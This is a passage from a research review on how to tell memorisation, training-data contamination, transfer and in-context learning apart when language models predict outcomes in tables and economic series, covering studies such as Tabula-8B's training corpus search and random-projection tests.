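A researcher might try to stop a model from using memorised outcomes by telling it to ignore everything after a certain date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and asked whether GDP growth in each quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right for 97.6% of quarters before 2010, 98.0% of those between 2010 and its real training cut-off, and 40% of those after the real cut-off.

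Their theoretical argument explains why such instructions can't turn an old dataset into a new one. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the trained model, and $\theta_t$ the parameters that the same training would have produced from data up to time $t$. The researcher wants the answer $Y_t^\star$ but observes $Y$:

$$Y_t^\star = \arg\max_y S_{\theta_t}(y;\,Q_t) \qquad\qquad Y = \arg\max_y S_{\theta}(y;\,Q_t, P)$$

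Here $S$ is the score a model gives to each possible answer $y$, $Q_t$ is the question and $P$ is the instruction to forget. The instruction changes the prompt, but the model's parameters $\theta$ still contain what it learned about later events. A correct answer could therefore come from skill or memory, and a wrong one could be a genuine forecast or an imitation of a forecaster who didn't know the outcome.

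Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that the answers alone provide no information about what the model would have predicted without the later data. This is true without further assumptions, but modest ones make the answers informative. One such assumption, which few people would doubt, is that GPT-4o's forecasting skill did not collapse by coincidence in the month its training data ended.

The 40% is a very rough estimate, because the period after the cut-off contained only six quarters of GDP data. A score of 40% could be two right out of five. A model with a true accuracy of 98% would almost never do that badly, so the recall clearly stopped at the cut-off. But a model with a true accuracy of 75% would do that badly about one time in ten. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that a small sample from after the cut-off cannot reliably separate skill from memory, so researchers shouldn't use one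 as a quick check on results from old data.

Hiding names and dates doesn't make old data equivalent to unseen data either. When the researchers removed companies, numbers, places and dates from earnings call transcripts, GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. For Apple, it also got the quarter and year right 93% of the time.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a test that uses only the old data. For each item, the researcher asks the model to recall only whether the outcome went up or down, then uses a regression to test whether the model's forecasts are more accurate for items it is more likely to recall. If they are, memory probably contributes to the forecasts. But well-known companies may be both easier to recall and easier to predict, so the researcher would have to control for how well known each company is.

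### Approximate memory

Models recall some data less exactly than GPT-4o recalled job figures. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for US economic statistics going back to the 1940s. It recalled unemployment and inflation well, but missed many of the short-term swings in GDP and industrial production. Its GDP figures mixed the first official estimates with later revisions, regardless of which the prompt asked for. A test that counted only exact matches would miss much of this knowledge. Crane and colleagues found less accurate recall than Lopez-Lira and colleagues did, and suggest that the model or the prompts explain the difference.

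Several leading models of early 2026 still recalled past events only approximately. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) asked four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, about 1,300 events from 2023 and 2024 on which people had placed bets. A model scored 1 if it recalled the outcome with accurate supporting facts and 0.5 if it recalled the outcome but got some facts wrong. Average scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.87 across models and subjects, and were highest for elections and economics. Models may therefore have a large advantage on old forecasting questions without remembering the details.

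### When a dataset counts as new

Comparing old datasets with new ones also requires knowing what was in the model's training data. Bordt and colleagues produced their main results with a version of GPT-4 that had a December 2023 cut-off. This version could give the column names and permitted values of Spaceship Titanic, one of the "new" datasets, released in 2022, so its training data probably included a description of that dataset. But an older version with a 2021 cut-off scored about the same in a limited set of runs, so this probably did not affect the results much.

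Whether a dataset is new also depends on the model. Bordt and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, but warned that these later models might have been trained on some of the newer datasets. Grushina and colleagues make an exception for GLM-4.7 Flash because it came out too recently for them to find enough datasets that were new to it.

A recent release date doesn't guarantee that the data are recent. The ICU dataset counted as new because Bordt and colleagues created it themselves, but they derived its 102 patients from a file published in 2018. The star data in TabLens may also be older than their release. Grushina and colleagues describe the features as similar to those of Hipparcos, a satellite whose star catalogue appeared in 1997. GPT-4o-mini's near-perfect score could come from having seen the catalogue or from knowledge of basic astronomy, since a star's brightness,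 distance and colour are nearly enough to tell a giant from a dwarf.

The safest test is to have a model predict data that do not yet exist. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) introduces LiveMacroEval, in which models predict economic indicators before the official figures come out. Researchers could do the same with a table by collecting predictions before anyone knows the labels. With crime reports, for example, they could ask a model on the day of each incident whether the police will make an arrest.

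Testing a model on events that have not yet happened rules out memory of the answers, but not transfer. Bhaskara and colleagues also ran a test of this kind. On average, a model's forecasts were closer to the betting odds when it better recalled similar past events. The cause is uncertain, since a model that has read more about a subject may both remember more and forecast better. Either way, performance on new questions can depend heavily on what a model learned from old ones.

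## Prediction on invented data

If a researcher invents a table with meaningless column names and an arbitrary rule for the labels, a model has nothing to remember and almost nothing to transfer. It could still transfer a method, for instance if training on many small tables had made it good at finding patterns in rows of numbers. But it can only learn the rule from the solved examples in the prompt, so scores on invented data give some idea of how much in-context learning could contribute to a score on a real table.

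### A straight boundary

In 2024 Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a very simple problem of this kind. Each row $x_i$ consists of $d$ numbers drawn from a normal distribution. A hidden list of $d$ weights, $z$, comes from the same distribution, and the label is

$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_i^\top z \geq 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The label is 1 if the weighted sum of the row's values is at least zero. With two columns, a straight line divides the points into the two classes. The classes are equally common, so guessing scores 50%.

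With 20 examples and two columns, both models did about as well as logistic regression and the nearest-neighbour method, which copies the label of the most similar example. With more columns, every method got worse, because it is harder to estimate many weights than two from 20 examples. But the language models got worse faster than the simple methods, and only this extra decline is evidence of a weakness in the language models.

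Bordt and colleagues then fixed the number of columns at eight and increased the number of examples. GPT-3.5 hardly improved. GPT-4 improved steadily, and with 200 examples it matched the nearest-neighbour method but still did worse than logistic regression. Nearest neighbour is a weak baseline here because it uses one example at a time and doesn't exploit the straight boundary.

They concluded that much of the models' success on new real tables came from general knowledge. These models are now old, but a 2026 study found the same weakness in a much newer one.

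### Five possible reasons for failure

Garnelo and Czarnecki tried to find out why language models do badly at learning from tables. They tested Claude Opus 4.6 on the 11 datasets that remained after their checks, including the withheld-class test for memorisation. Nine are real and two are invented, and one of the invented ones is almost the same straight-boundary problem, with 32 columns. The columns had numbers instead of names. For each table they converted the accuracy $A$ into a score

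$$\frac{A - A_{\text{majority}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{majority}}}$$

which is 0 for always giving the most common class and 1 for matching the best of eight classical methods. On the unaltered tables, Claude averaged 0.42. They then tested five possible reasons for the shortfall.

| Possible reason | Test | Result for Claude |
|---|---|---|
| The classes overlap | Move one class away from the other in five steps | About 0.4 even with the classes fully apart, where the classical methods succeeded |
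| CSV text hides the columns | Add the answer as an extra column | Near-perfect copying at most widths |
| Long decimals are hard to process | Round to 1, 4 or 8 decimal places | No change |
| There are too many rows to label at once | Ask for a half or a quarter of them at a time | 0.41 in both cases |
| There are too many columns | Change the number of columns by random projection | Score fell as columns increased |

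In a random projection, each new column is a randomly weighted sum of all the original columns. Garnelo and Czarnecki projected each table to 1, 2, 4 and so on, up to its original number of columns. The projection removes the original values, so a model can no longer recognise the rows, and a real table becomes almost as good as an invented one for ruling out memory.

The eight classical methods stayed level or improved as the number of columns rose, because more columns preserve more of the original information. Claude's score fell by an average of 0.009 per column. With about 16 or more columns, Claude did no better on most tables than always giving the most common class. The trend is noisy, with a correlation of −0.21 between score and number of columns.

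A second version of the test gives clearer evidence. It takes 20 invented two-column problems, in which the classes form patterns such as spirals, rings and checkerboards, and projects them to as many as 64 columns. (These 20 problems and the 11 tables make up the paper's 31 datasets.) Every new column is a mixture of the original two, so almost any two columns contain all the information, and a model that used only those two would face roughly the original problem. The classical methods again stayed level or improved, while Claude's score fell rapidly. The extra columns therefore hurt Claude even though they removed no information.

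### How the model predicts in two columns

With two columns, Claude's answers resemble those of methods that rely on the closest examples. Garnelo and Czarnecki gave it 60 labelled points and asked it to label a grid of 400 others. Its labels matched those of a Gaussian process, which gives nearby examples the most influence, on 91.6% of the grid, and those of nearest neighbour on 91.0%. Qwen3-235B's labels were also closest to those of distance-based methods.

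But resembling a sensible method doesn't guarantee good predictions. In a separate run, Claude had 160 labelled points and also had to explain its rule. In 10 of the 20 problems, neither its predictions nor its explanation matched the true pattern.

On the main benchmark, whose tables have up to 60 columns, the most similar of 252 classical models gave the same answer as Claude on only 64.8% of rows. Replacing a growing share of each model's answers with the most common class, to imitate a method that guesses more as tables get wider, raised this agreement by at most 0.64 points. Claude's accuracy on these tables was about 64.3%, almost the same as its agreement with the most similar model. So the classical models may match Claude mostly where both are right, which would leave its mistakes unexplained.

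*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on narrow tables. Qwen3 models were given up to 49 examples of an invented function with one to four inputs and asked for its value at a new point. Their errors came close to those of an ideal Gaussian process and were well below those of nearest neighbour, with no noticeable loss of accuracy as the number of inputs increased.

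Beating nearest neighbour is weak evidence of learning here, because the noise in the data was as large as the signal. Nearest neighbour copies the noise, so a program that always answered zero, the average value, would do at least as well as nearest neighbour. The model also performed close to the Gaussian process, which is better evidence of learning. But the data had only four inputs, so this result doesn't contradict the failure on wide tables.

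### Single answers without tools

Garnelo and Czarnecki's results apply to a model that answers in one pass, without tools and in at most 16,000 tokens. Each of their invented tables has 120 example rows and 30 rows to label. Comparing every unlabelled row with every example over 32 columns takes 115,200 subtractions, so the model could not have written out even the nearest-neighbour method within the token limit. Asking for fewer labels at a time didn't help, but even a quarter of those subtractions would have been far too many to write out.

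A model that can run code doesn't have this limit, because it can fit a logistic regression to the examples with a few lines of Python. A high score from such a model on an invented table would be unsurprising, and a high score on a wide real table would be much weaker evidence of prior knowledge.

Language models can also help design the software that makes the predictions. *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) had a language model write alternative components for conventional table models, then used a standard search procedure to choose among them. This improved the average ranking of nearly every type of table model across 45 datasets.

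In *SleuthBench* (2026), six language models still struggled to find patterns that researchers had planted in tables of 1,000 rows, even when they used Python. Unlike in a prediction task, where the question is already clear, the models had to work out what to look for.

The single-pass result also comes mainly from one model. Garnelo and Czarnecki ran only the two-column experiments on Qwen, and they say later models may behave differently.

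### Scores without any examples

Grushina and colleagues included 35 invented tables in TabLens. They generated the labels with random neural networks and made the problems harder in seven steps, from 5 columns and no hidden layers to 50 columns and nine layers. The prompts had no meaningful column names or task description. Without examples, GPT-4o-mini's AUC fell from 0.61 at the easiest level to 0.53 at the hardest. Grushina and colleagues take this as a sign that predicting without examples works best on simple datasets.

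This conclusion doesn't follow, because a model given no labels or meaningful names cannot learn the rule. Its true expected AUC is 0.5 at every level. The reported scores are higher because TabLens replaces any AUC below 0.5 with 1 minus that value.

The same scoring rule can also explain the fall. Suppose a model always answers 1 when the sum of the columns is positive. If the true boundary is straight, its AUC is

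$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the model's equal weights and the true weights. Two random directions are usually closer to a right angle in 50 dimensions than in five, so the AUC tends to be nearer 0.5 in wider tables. The third column of the table below gives this rule's average score after the correction, assuming normally distributed weights and a straight boundary at every level.

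| Columns | Hidden layers | Rule that ignores the labels | GPT-4o-mini, no examples | GPT-4o-mini, 16 examples | Qwen3-14B, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 9 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The results with 16 examples are more informative. The examples helped consistently only at the easiest level. This fits the other evidence that models struggle with wide tables, but the number of columns rises with the depth and width of the network, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Sixteen examples are also very few for learning a complicated rule with ten or more inputs. TabPFN-3 Plus, the model built for tables, did worse at the harder levels too.

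### Training a language model on invented tables

The weakness on wide tables is avoidable. In *MachineLearningLM*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B further on about 3 million invented prediction problems with 5 to 50 columns. They tested it on real tables without column names, with all numbers rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 999. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

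| Method | 8 examples | 64 examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 59.1 | 71.4 | 77.7 |
| Nearest neighbours (8) | 55.3 | 65.9 | 71.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 51.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained further | 58.4 | 70.0 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 57.8 | 60.4 | 62.5 |
| o3-mini | 57.0 | 59.6 | 58.8 |

The further training brought a small language model close to the performance of a random forest, so a language model can learn from many rows and columns. The larger general-purpose models started at about the same level but gained little from more examples, which suggests that ordinary training doesn't teach this skill well.

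The trained model had seen none of the test tables, and the invented tables shared no subject matter with them. It had learned how to learn from a table, and invented data do not rule out this kind of transfer. If developers gave a general-purpose model similar training, researchers could no longer assume that it needs prior knowledge to do well on a wide table.

### From invented tables to real ones

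When a model does well on a wide real table but fails on an invented one of the same width, the difference need not come from knowledge, because the real table may also be easier to learn from examples. GPT-4 got 90% right on the 13-column Wine table even in the statistical format, which removes the names and original scales, so that score can hardly come from knowledge of wine. Several of the measurements are good predictors by themselves, so a model can do well while ignoring most of the columns. In the straight-boundary problem with 13 columns, a column of average weight alone predicts the label only 59% of the time.

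The inference therefore needs an invented table that is as hard to learn as the real one. A researcher could train logistic regression on the same examples as the language model and choose an invented table on which the regression scores about the same as on the real table. A random projection of the real table would be another good comparison, although it also spreads a single strong predictor across many weak ones. If the language model still did much better on the real table, prior knowledge would be the most likely reason.

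GPT-4 had apparently not memorised ACS Income, and the evidence favours the view that it relied on prior knowledge to make predictions on this dataset. Its score fell by 21 points in the statistical format, even though conventional methods can learn about as well from that format as from the original.

Even a sound comparison can't divide a score neatly into knowledge and in-context learning, because each can compensate for the other. On the 24 established datasets in TabLens, column names and a task description raised GPT-4o-mini's AUC by 0.10 when the prompt had no examples, but by only 0.03 when it had 64. With 64 examples and neither names nor description, the model reached an AUC of about 0.76. Some of that may come from knowledge, since readable values such as `Bachelor` remained in the prompt, but it is well above what the straight-boundary experiments might suggest.

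*Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model* (Ding, 2026) found that examples added little when the prompt had meaningful column names. Across 18 tables, five examples lowered the error of small GPT-4.1 models by a median of 0.06. In a separate test, using 20 examples instead of one typically removed only about 6% of the error that more examples could in principle remove, while a conventional method would typically remove about 78%. These results don't show how well a model would do with examples alone, without meaningful names.

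Private data with meaningful names allow the opposite test. *VRLLM* (2026) gave models 10,000 transactions from a company's own records, with descriptive field names but no solved examples. GPT-6 Astra did much better than earlier models, though *VRLLM* found that precise predictions still required training on the company's labelled data. If the records had stayed private, GPT-6 Astra's advantage could not have come from memory of the dataset or structure learned from it, nor from examples in the prompt. It could have come from transfer or general knowledge, which the experiment can't separate.

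## Searching the training data for the answers

To distinguish transfer from zero-shot prediction, a researcher needs to know what the model trained on, which most developers keep secret. When the data are public, the researcher can search them for the test rows, copies of the dataset under other names, and unrelated documents that contain the same answers.

### Tabula-8B and its training tables

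Much of the evidence concerns Tabula-8B, a version of Llama 3 that Josh Gardner, Juan Perdomo and Ludwig Schmidt introduced in 2024 in *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling*. They trained it on T4, a collection of 4 million tables with 2.1 billion rows that they filtered from TabLib.

They turned each row into short sentences, such as "The date is 2015-03-22", followed by a question about one column and a list of possible answers. A program chose the column at random from those that met certain rules. If the column was numerical, the program divided its values into ranges and the model had to pick one. The training rewarded the model only for producing the answer, not for predicting the rest of the row.

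With 1 to 32 solved examples in its prompt, Tabula-8B was 5 to 15 percentage points more accurate than XGBoost (a program for gradient-boosted trees) and TabPFN given the same examples. Gardner and colleagues call this transfer learning, which they define as solving prediction tasks on data that the model did not train on. That definition includes zero-shot prediction from general knowledge.

Because TabLib's tables are public, T4 could easily contain the test tables. Gardner and colleagues looked for them by column name. Their looser check flagged a test table if some table in T4 had all of its column names, which was true of 102 of the 329 test tables (31%). The stricter check also required the same number of columns and flagged 62 (19%).

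All the models were more accurate, and Tabula-8B's lead over XGBoost was larger, on the unflagged tables than on the flagged ones. Gardner and colleagues found no clear evidence that contamination had affected their results. They suspected that many of the flagged tables were false alarms, because column names such as `Date` and `Close` occur in many unrelated tables.

Missed copies are a more serious problem for this conclusion. If someone has renamed a single column in a copy, it no longer matches the test table, and the table is wrongly counted as clean. Both groups then contain leaked tables, so comparing the groups could miss a real effect of contamination.

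### What the corpus contained

Gorla and Puduppully re-examined Tabula-8B on 165 of the test tables, all from Kaggle. T4 has millions of files in about 150 archives, too many for them to search completely, so they concentrated on the datasets where Tabula-8B was most accurate. They searched for distinctive names and ID numbers, combinations of values unlikely to occur together by chance, and the facts needed to answer the question.

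The copy of the women's employment test contains all 753 rows and their answers, but a check that compares column names would have missed it because some of the names differ. The test table's `kids618` and `nwifeinc` columns are called `k618` and `inc` in the copy.

Five of the ten top-scoring datasets contain daily prices of shares, an index or Bitcoin. The task is to choose which of four ranges contains the closing price. For each of the five, Gorla and Puduppully print at least one test row that also occurs in T4 with the closing price included. They found one Bitcoin row in three parts of T4 and another in four. They don't report what share of the test rows they found in T4.

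In another dataset, the task is to name the main type of a Pokémon character, such as fire or water. Gorla and Puduppully searched T4 for the 98 characters that a comparison model had got wrong, and found all of them there with the right type.

For the weekday task, 637 of the 844 records that pair 30 November 2021 with Tuesday come from power-grid monitoring. Others come from bus schedules, transit delay reports and a table of prayer times. The paper reports no searches for other pairs of date and weekday.

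By their count, eight of the ten top-scoring datasets are contaminated.

### Whether the model needed the stored answers

Tabula-8B was trained on only a sample of T4, so finding a dataset in T4 doesn't show that the model saw all of it. According to Gardner and colleagues, the model trained on about 8 billion of T4's 100 billion tokens, and their batch sizes imply about 24 million of its 2.1 billion rows. Gorla and Puduppully's claim that the model saw every row of the women's employment test during training therefore doesn't follow. Even if the sample included a particular Bitcoin table, the program could have chosen any of about six columns as the target. If it chose a column other than the closing price, the closing price was in the text, but the model wasn't trained to predict it.

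Several of these tasks can also be solved without memory. The table gives percentage accuracy from the 2024 paper. XGBoost learned only from the solved examples, so it had no access to T4.

| Task | Tabula-8B, no examples | Tabula-8B, 4 examples | XGBoost, 4 examples | XGBoost, 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's employment | 89.1 | 99.2 | 50.8 | 98.6 |
| Bitcoin price | 100.0 | 99.2 | 24.7 | 89.9 |
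| Netflix share price | 100.0 | 99.2 | 26.1 | 88.4 |
| Weekday of a workout | 98.4 | 99.2 | 15.1 | 16.4 |
| Pokémon type | 97.7 | 98.4 | 6.0 | 12.8 |

The women's employment data include the hours each woman worked. In the published prompt, a woman with 1,640 hours is in the labour force, while the woman in the test question, who has zero hours and a wage of zero, is not. XGBoost needed only 32 rows to learn the pattern. Tabula-8B improved by 10 points when given four examples, which suggests that it was learning a rule from them, although examples can also help a model recall what it has memorised. Removing the hours and wage columns would be an easy way to test whether it was learning a rule.

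The price tasks are even easier. The prompt lists the four ranges and gives the day's opening, highest and lowest prices, along with an adjusted closing price that is often identical to the closing price. A program that picked the range containing the adjusted price would nearly always be right. XGBoost does worse because it has to learn the range limits from its examples. Gorla and Puduppully recognise this shortcut and attribute the high scores to some combination of it and memorisation.

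Weekdays and Pokémon types are different because 32 rows are not enough to learn them. Tabula-8B must have learned them in training, but not necessarily from T4. Gorla and Puduppully also tuned a version of Llama 3 without T4, and it got 94.2% of the weekdays and 96.8% of the Pokémon types right. Llama 3 had evidently learned most of what these tasks require before Gardner and colleagues trained it on tables.

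### How to classify the weekday task

Whether the weekday task is an example of contamination, transfer or ordinary knowledge depends on the definitions:

| Definition | Does it apply to the weekday task? |
|---|---|
| Contamination: the test data were in the training data | Apparently not, since the search found no workout records |
| Contamination, as Gorla and Puduppully use the word: the training data make the task solvable from memory | Yes |
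| Transfer: the model learned from other datasets with similar columns | Yes, if it learned the weekdays from tables such as the transit records |
| Zero-shot prediction: the model uses general knowledge and reasoning | Yes, if it learned them from calendars and articles, or can work them out |

Verbatim memorisation of the workout file is not an option, because anyone with a calendar can infer the weekday from the date.

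The wider definition of contamination suits Gorla and Puduppully's question, which was whether Tabula-8B had learned to reason about tables. Naming weekdays is not evidence of that, wherever the model learned them. But the definition is hard to limit, because almost any correct use of general knowledge could count as contamination.

The narrower definition is more useful for predicting how well the model will do on new data. If a model can give the weekday of every date in 2021, it can do so for any table from that year, including an unpublished one. Its score on the workout data is therefore a fair estimate of its score on similar records.

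Testing the model on dates from 2087 could show whether it recalls weekdays or calculates them. Few tables contain such dates, so a model that had only stored date-weekday pairs would do badly, while one that could calculate weekdays would do about as well as it did on the earlier dates. If the model relied on recall, it would still be unclear whether it had learned the pairs from tables or from ordinary text.

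### Comparison with the commonest answer

Gardner and colleagues compare Tabula-8B's zero-shot accuracy with random guessing, which gets 50% right when there are two possible answers. Gorla and Puduppully use a stricter standard, the majority-class baseline, which always gives the most common answer in the test set. The difference matters most when one answer is very common. On a stroke dataset, Tabula-8B got 94.9% right when given four examples, the same as the baseline.

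The gains in this table are percentage points above the majority-class baseline.

| Type of task | Datasets | Average gain | Median gain | Datasets with no gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two possible answers | 64 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 30 |
| More than two categories | 55 | 10.9 | −0.3 | 30 |
| Four ranges of a number | 46 | 35.6 | 32.9 | 5 |

Tabula-8B's good average therefore comes mainly from tasks with numerical ranges, and the price series are among the easiest of those. On a typical dataset with categories, it did no better than a program that ignores the row.

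But a gain of zero doesn't mean that the model has learned nothing. The baseline uses the frequencies in the test set, and four examples can't show a model that 95% of people have not had a stroke. Cohen's kappa is a fairer measure of whether the answers are related to the truth:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_c}{1 - A_c}$$

Here $A$ is the model's accuracy and $A_c$ is the accuracy it would get if it gave each answer as often as it actually did, but on random rows. On a dataset of Uber trips, Tabula-8B got 84.5% right, below the baseline's 93.2%. Its kappa was 0.167, which implies that $A_c$ was about 81%, so the model did somewhat better than chance. Of the 65 datasets with no gain, only 12 had a kappa below zero.

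### A control trained without tables

To find out how much of Tabula-8B's performance came from training on tables, Gorla and Puduppully made a control from the same Llama 3 model. They fine-tuned it on 50,000 general instructions and answers, such as a request for tips on staying healthy, from a dataset called Alpaca. They then gave the control, which they also call Alpaca, the same rows as Tabula-8B, with four solved examples. These are the averages for the 119 datasets where the answer is a category:

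| Model | Accuracy | Gain over the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, not tuned | 47.7% | −9.4 points |
| Alpaca | 58.6% | 1.6 points |
| Tabula-8B | 63.5% | 6.5 points |

Gorla and Puduppully emphasise that Alpaca reached 92.2% of Tabula-8B's accuracy. This makes the two models look more alike than they are. Always giving the commonest answer would score 57.0% on average, which is already about 90% of Tabula-8B's accuracy. Measured by gain over that baseline, Alpaca achieved only a quarter of what Tabula-8B did:

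$$\frac{58.6}{63.5} \approx 0.92 \qquad\qquad \frac{57.0}{63.5} \approx 0.90 \qquad\qquad \frac{1.6}{6.5} \approx 0.25$$

They also calculate that general instructions account for 69% of Tabula-8B's improvement over the original Llama 3. Much of that improvement is probably learning to give a valid answer. On a weather dataset, for example, the original model got 0.1% right, although always giving the most common answer would have scored 44%.

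Tabula-8B's median gain was zero, so leaked datasets could still explain its larger average gain. Gorla and Puduppully repeated the calculation without five suspect datasets, including the weekday, Pokémon and women's employment tasks. Tabula-8B's average gain fell to 4.3 points and Alpaca's to 0.3, which narrowed the gap between them by only about a sixth, from 4.9 points to 4.1. The remaining gap could come from undetected leaks, from transfer, or from practice at answering this kind of question.

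Gorla and Puduppully also trained Alpaca on only 50,000 examples and adjusted just a small set of added parameters, while Gardner and colleagues trained Tabula-8B on millions of rows and adjusted the whole model. A better control would have had as much training as Tabula-8B, but on text without tables.

### Stock prices and other numbers

On the tasks with numerical ranges, Alpaca did much worse than Tabula-8B. Gorla and Puduppully suspected that Alpaca was unfamiliar with the format, so they made a second control, Alpaca+Q, by adding 10,000 training examples of such questions from 20 datasets. They then compared the models on the other 26 datasets. Gains are again in points above the score from always giving the most common answer.

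| Datasets | Number | Tabula-8B | Alpaca+Q | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock and financial | 12 | 66.1 | 48.2 | 17.9 |
| Other | 14 | 6.5 | 6.7 | −0.1 |
| All | 26 | 34.0 | 25.8 | 8.2 |

The 17.9-point gap appears only on the financial datasets, as one would expect if Tabula-8B had memorised prices. Gorla and Puduppully attribute the remaining advantage to contamination.

But practice could produce the same pattern. Since the adjusted price nearly always reveals the answer, Alpaca+Q's mistakes on these tasks are mostly failures to compare a number with a range. It got 83% on the Bitcoin dataset, where a one-line program could be almost perfect. Tabula-8B had trained on far more questions about ranges, so it may have been better at the comparison. A researcher could separate the two explanations by multiplying all the prices and range limits by the same factor. The right answers would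 stay the same, but the numbers would no longer match anything in T4. If Tabula-8B still got 99%, memorisation would be unlikely to explain its lead.

Alpaca+Q is also not a table-free control, because its extra examples came from tables. Some of those examples may have leaked test answers. Four of the 20 datasets used to tune Alpaca+Q are about insurance costs, as is one of the 26 test datasets, and all five are probably versions of the same Kaggle file. On that test dataset, Alpaca+Q scored 83% and Tabula-8B scored 66%. Without it, Tabula-8B's overall lead on these tasks would grow from 8.2 points to about 9.2.

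Gardner and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. They anticipated part of the criticism in their 2024 paper, where they noted that T4 may contain a test table that the model never trained on.

### What a search leaves open

Because Gorla and Puduppully searched only for top-scoring datasets, they can't show that leaked datasets get higher scores than others. T4 may contain just as many of the datasets on which Tabula-8B did badly. At least eight of the 165 test tables appear to be copies of Diabetes, a file so widely available that T4 probably contains it. Yet Tabula-8B and Alpaca both averaged only 69% on the eight. Searching T4 for a random sample of test tables, including low-scoring ones, would show whether a leak usually raises the score.

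Failing to find a dataset is also weak evidence that the model never saw it. Gorla and Puduppully describe their results as a lower bound, since they could have missed copies with other names or formats. Tabula-8B was also built on Llama 3, whose training data Meta has not published, so a table that is absent from T4 may still have been in Llama 3's data. A complete search requires a model such as OLMo, for which the Allen Institute for AI publishes all the training data.

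### Tools for searching open corpora

Trillions of tokens are far too many to read through for every query. *Infini-gram* (2024) introduced a search engine that can search a trillion tokens using a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. Because the list is sorted, all copies of a passage are next to each other, and each step of a search rules out half of the remaining positions. Searching a trillion positions takes about 40 steps, since $\log_2 10^{12} \approx 40$.

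*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) traces a model's output back to its training data. For each word in the model's answer, it finds the longest passage starting at that word that occurs word for word in the training data, then discards any passage that lies inside a longer match (described in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026, a review of research on how models work). In an answer about the singer Celine Dion, the matches included "Born on March 30, 1968, in".

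A match shows only that the words were in the training data, although the review presents searching for matches as a way to identify memorised content. The model may have learned Dion's date of birth from many documents that word it differently, and common phrases will match regardless of how the model came to write them.

Exact matching also fails when someone changes the names. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables and other identifiers. OLMoTrace did well on seven-token passages, which often contained no renamed identifier. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival tool on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Each new name broke the match, and the remaining short pieces occurred in many unrelated documents.

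Tables would cause the same problem if each value came with its column name, as in Tabula-8B's prompts. In a CSV file the names usually appear only on the first line, so renaming a column leaves the other lines unchanged. But reordering the columns, rounding the numbers or adding a space after each comma would prevent a match.

Single numbers, by contrast, match too easily. Among T4's 2.1 billion rows, a combination of values is likely to turn up by chance unless it is rarer than about one in 2.1 billion, or 31 bits. A weight from Adult provides about 14 bits, so a search for `83311` alone could find unrelated order numbers or populations. A search for the weights of three consecutive people would be very unlikely to match anything but a copy of Adult.

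OLMoTrace traces only what the model has written, which in dataset completion may be a single value, so a researcher would have to search for the answer together with the visible part of the row. Even then, searching for one unbroken string would miss many of the records behind the weekday result, because a table can have other columns between the date and the weekday. A tool designed for tables would search for records that contain the same values in any order, under any column names and in any common format. Gorla and Puduppully note that no established method for this exists yet.

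## Training models with and without the dataset

Training one model with the dataset and another without it is the only design that directly measures how exposure affects the score. The two models differ in nothing else and are asked the same questions, so the difficulty and wording of the questions can't explain a difference in score. In most other tests of memorisation, researchers start with a finished model and try to infer what it saw in training. Altered tables and new datasets change the questions, and a search of the training data doesn't measure the effect on the score.

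### Four matched models

The ideal experiment for separating the four explanations uses four models with the same architecture, the same general training text and the same amount of training. The researcher first removes the dataset and closely related datasets from the general text, then adds something different for each model. The first model gets the dataset itself. The second gets new rows resampled from the same distribution, so it can learn how the columns relate without seeing the rows under test. The third gets a similar dataset, and the fourth gets unrelated text. All four models then complete the same rows of the original dataset.

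These are invented scores for three columns of Adult, in per cent:

| Added to the training data | Weight | Education number | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset ($D$) | 40 | 99 | 86 |
| Resampled rows ($R$) | 0 | 99 | 82 |
| A similar dataset ($S$) | 0 | 35 | 81 |
| Neither ($N$) | 0 | 25 | 77 |

If $A$ is a model's accuracy, the score of the model that trained on Adult splits into four parts:

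$$A_D = (A_D - A_R) + (A_R - A_S) + (A_S - A_N) + A_N$$

| Explanation | Contrast | Weight | Education number | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim memorisation | $A_D - A_R$ | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| Learned conditional structure | $A_R - A_S$ | 0 | 64 | 1 |
| Transfer | $A_S - A_N$ | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Zero-shot prediction | $A_N$ | 0 | 25 | 77 |

In this example, the model gets weights right only because it memorised them, and it gets most education numbers right because it learned the code from Adult. Neither memorisation nor learning from Adult contributes much to its 86% on income. The contrast for memorisation applies counterfactual memorisation to a whole file.

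Researchers can no longer collect new rows for a 1994 survey of Americans, but splitting the existing file at random works just as well. They train a model on one half and test it on both. The halves come from the same distribution, so a higher score on the training half is evidence of memorisation.

The division between structure and transfer still depends on how closely the similar dataset resembles the original. The parts may also overlap in an ordinary model trained on both Adult and similar datasets, since it could have learned what graduates earn from either.

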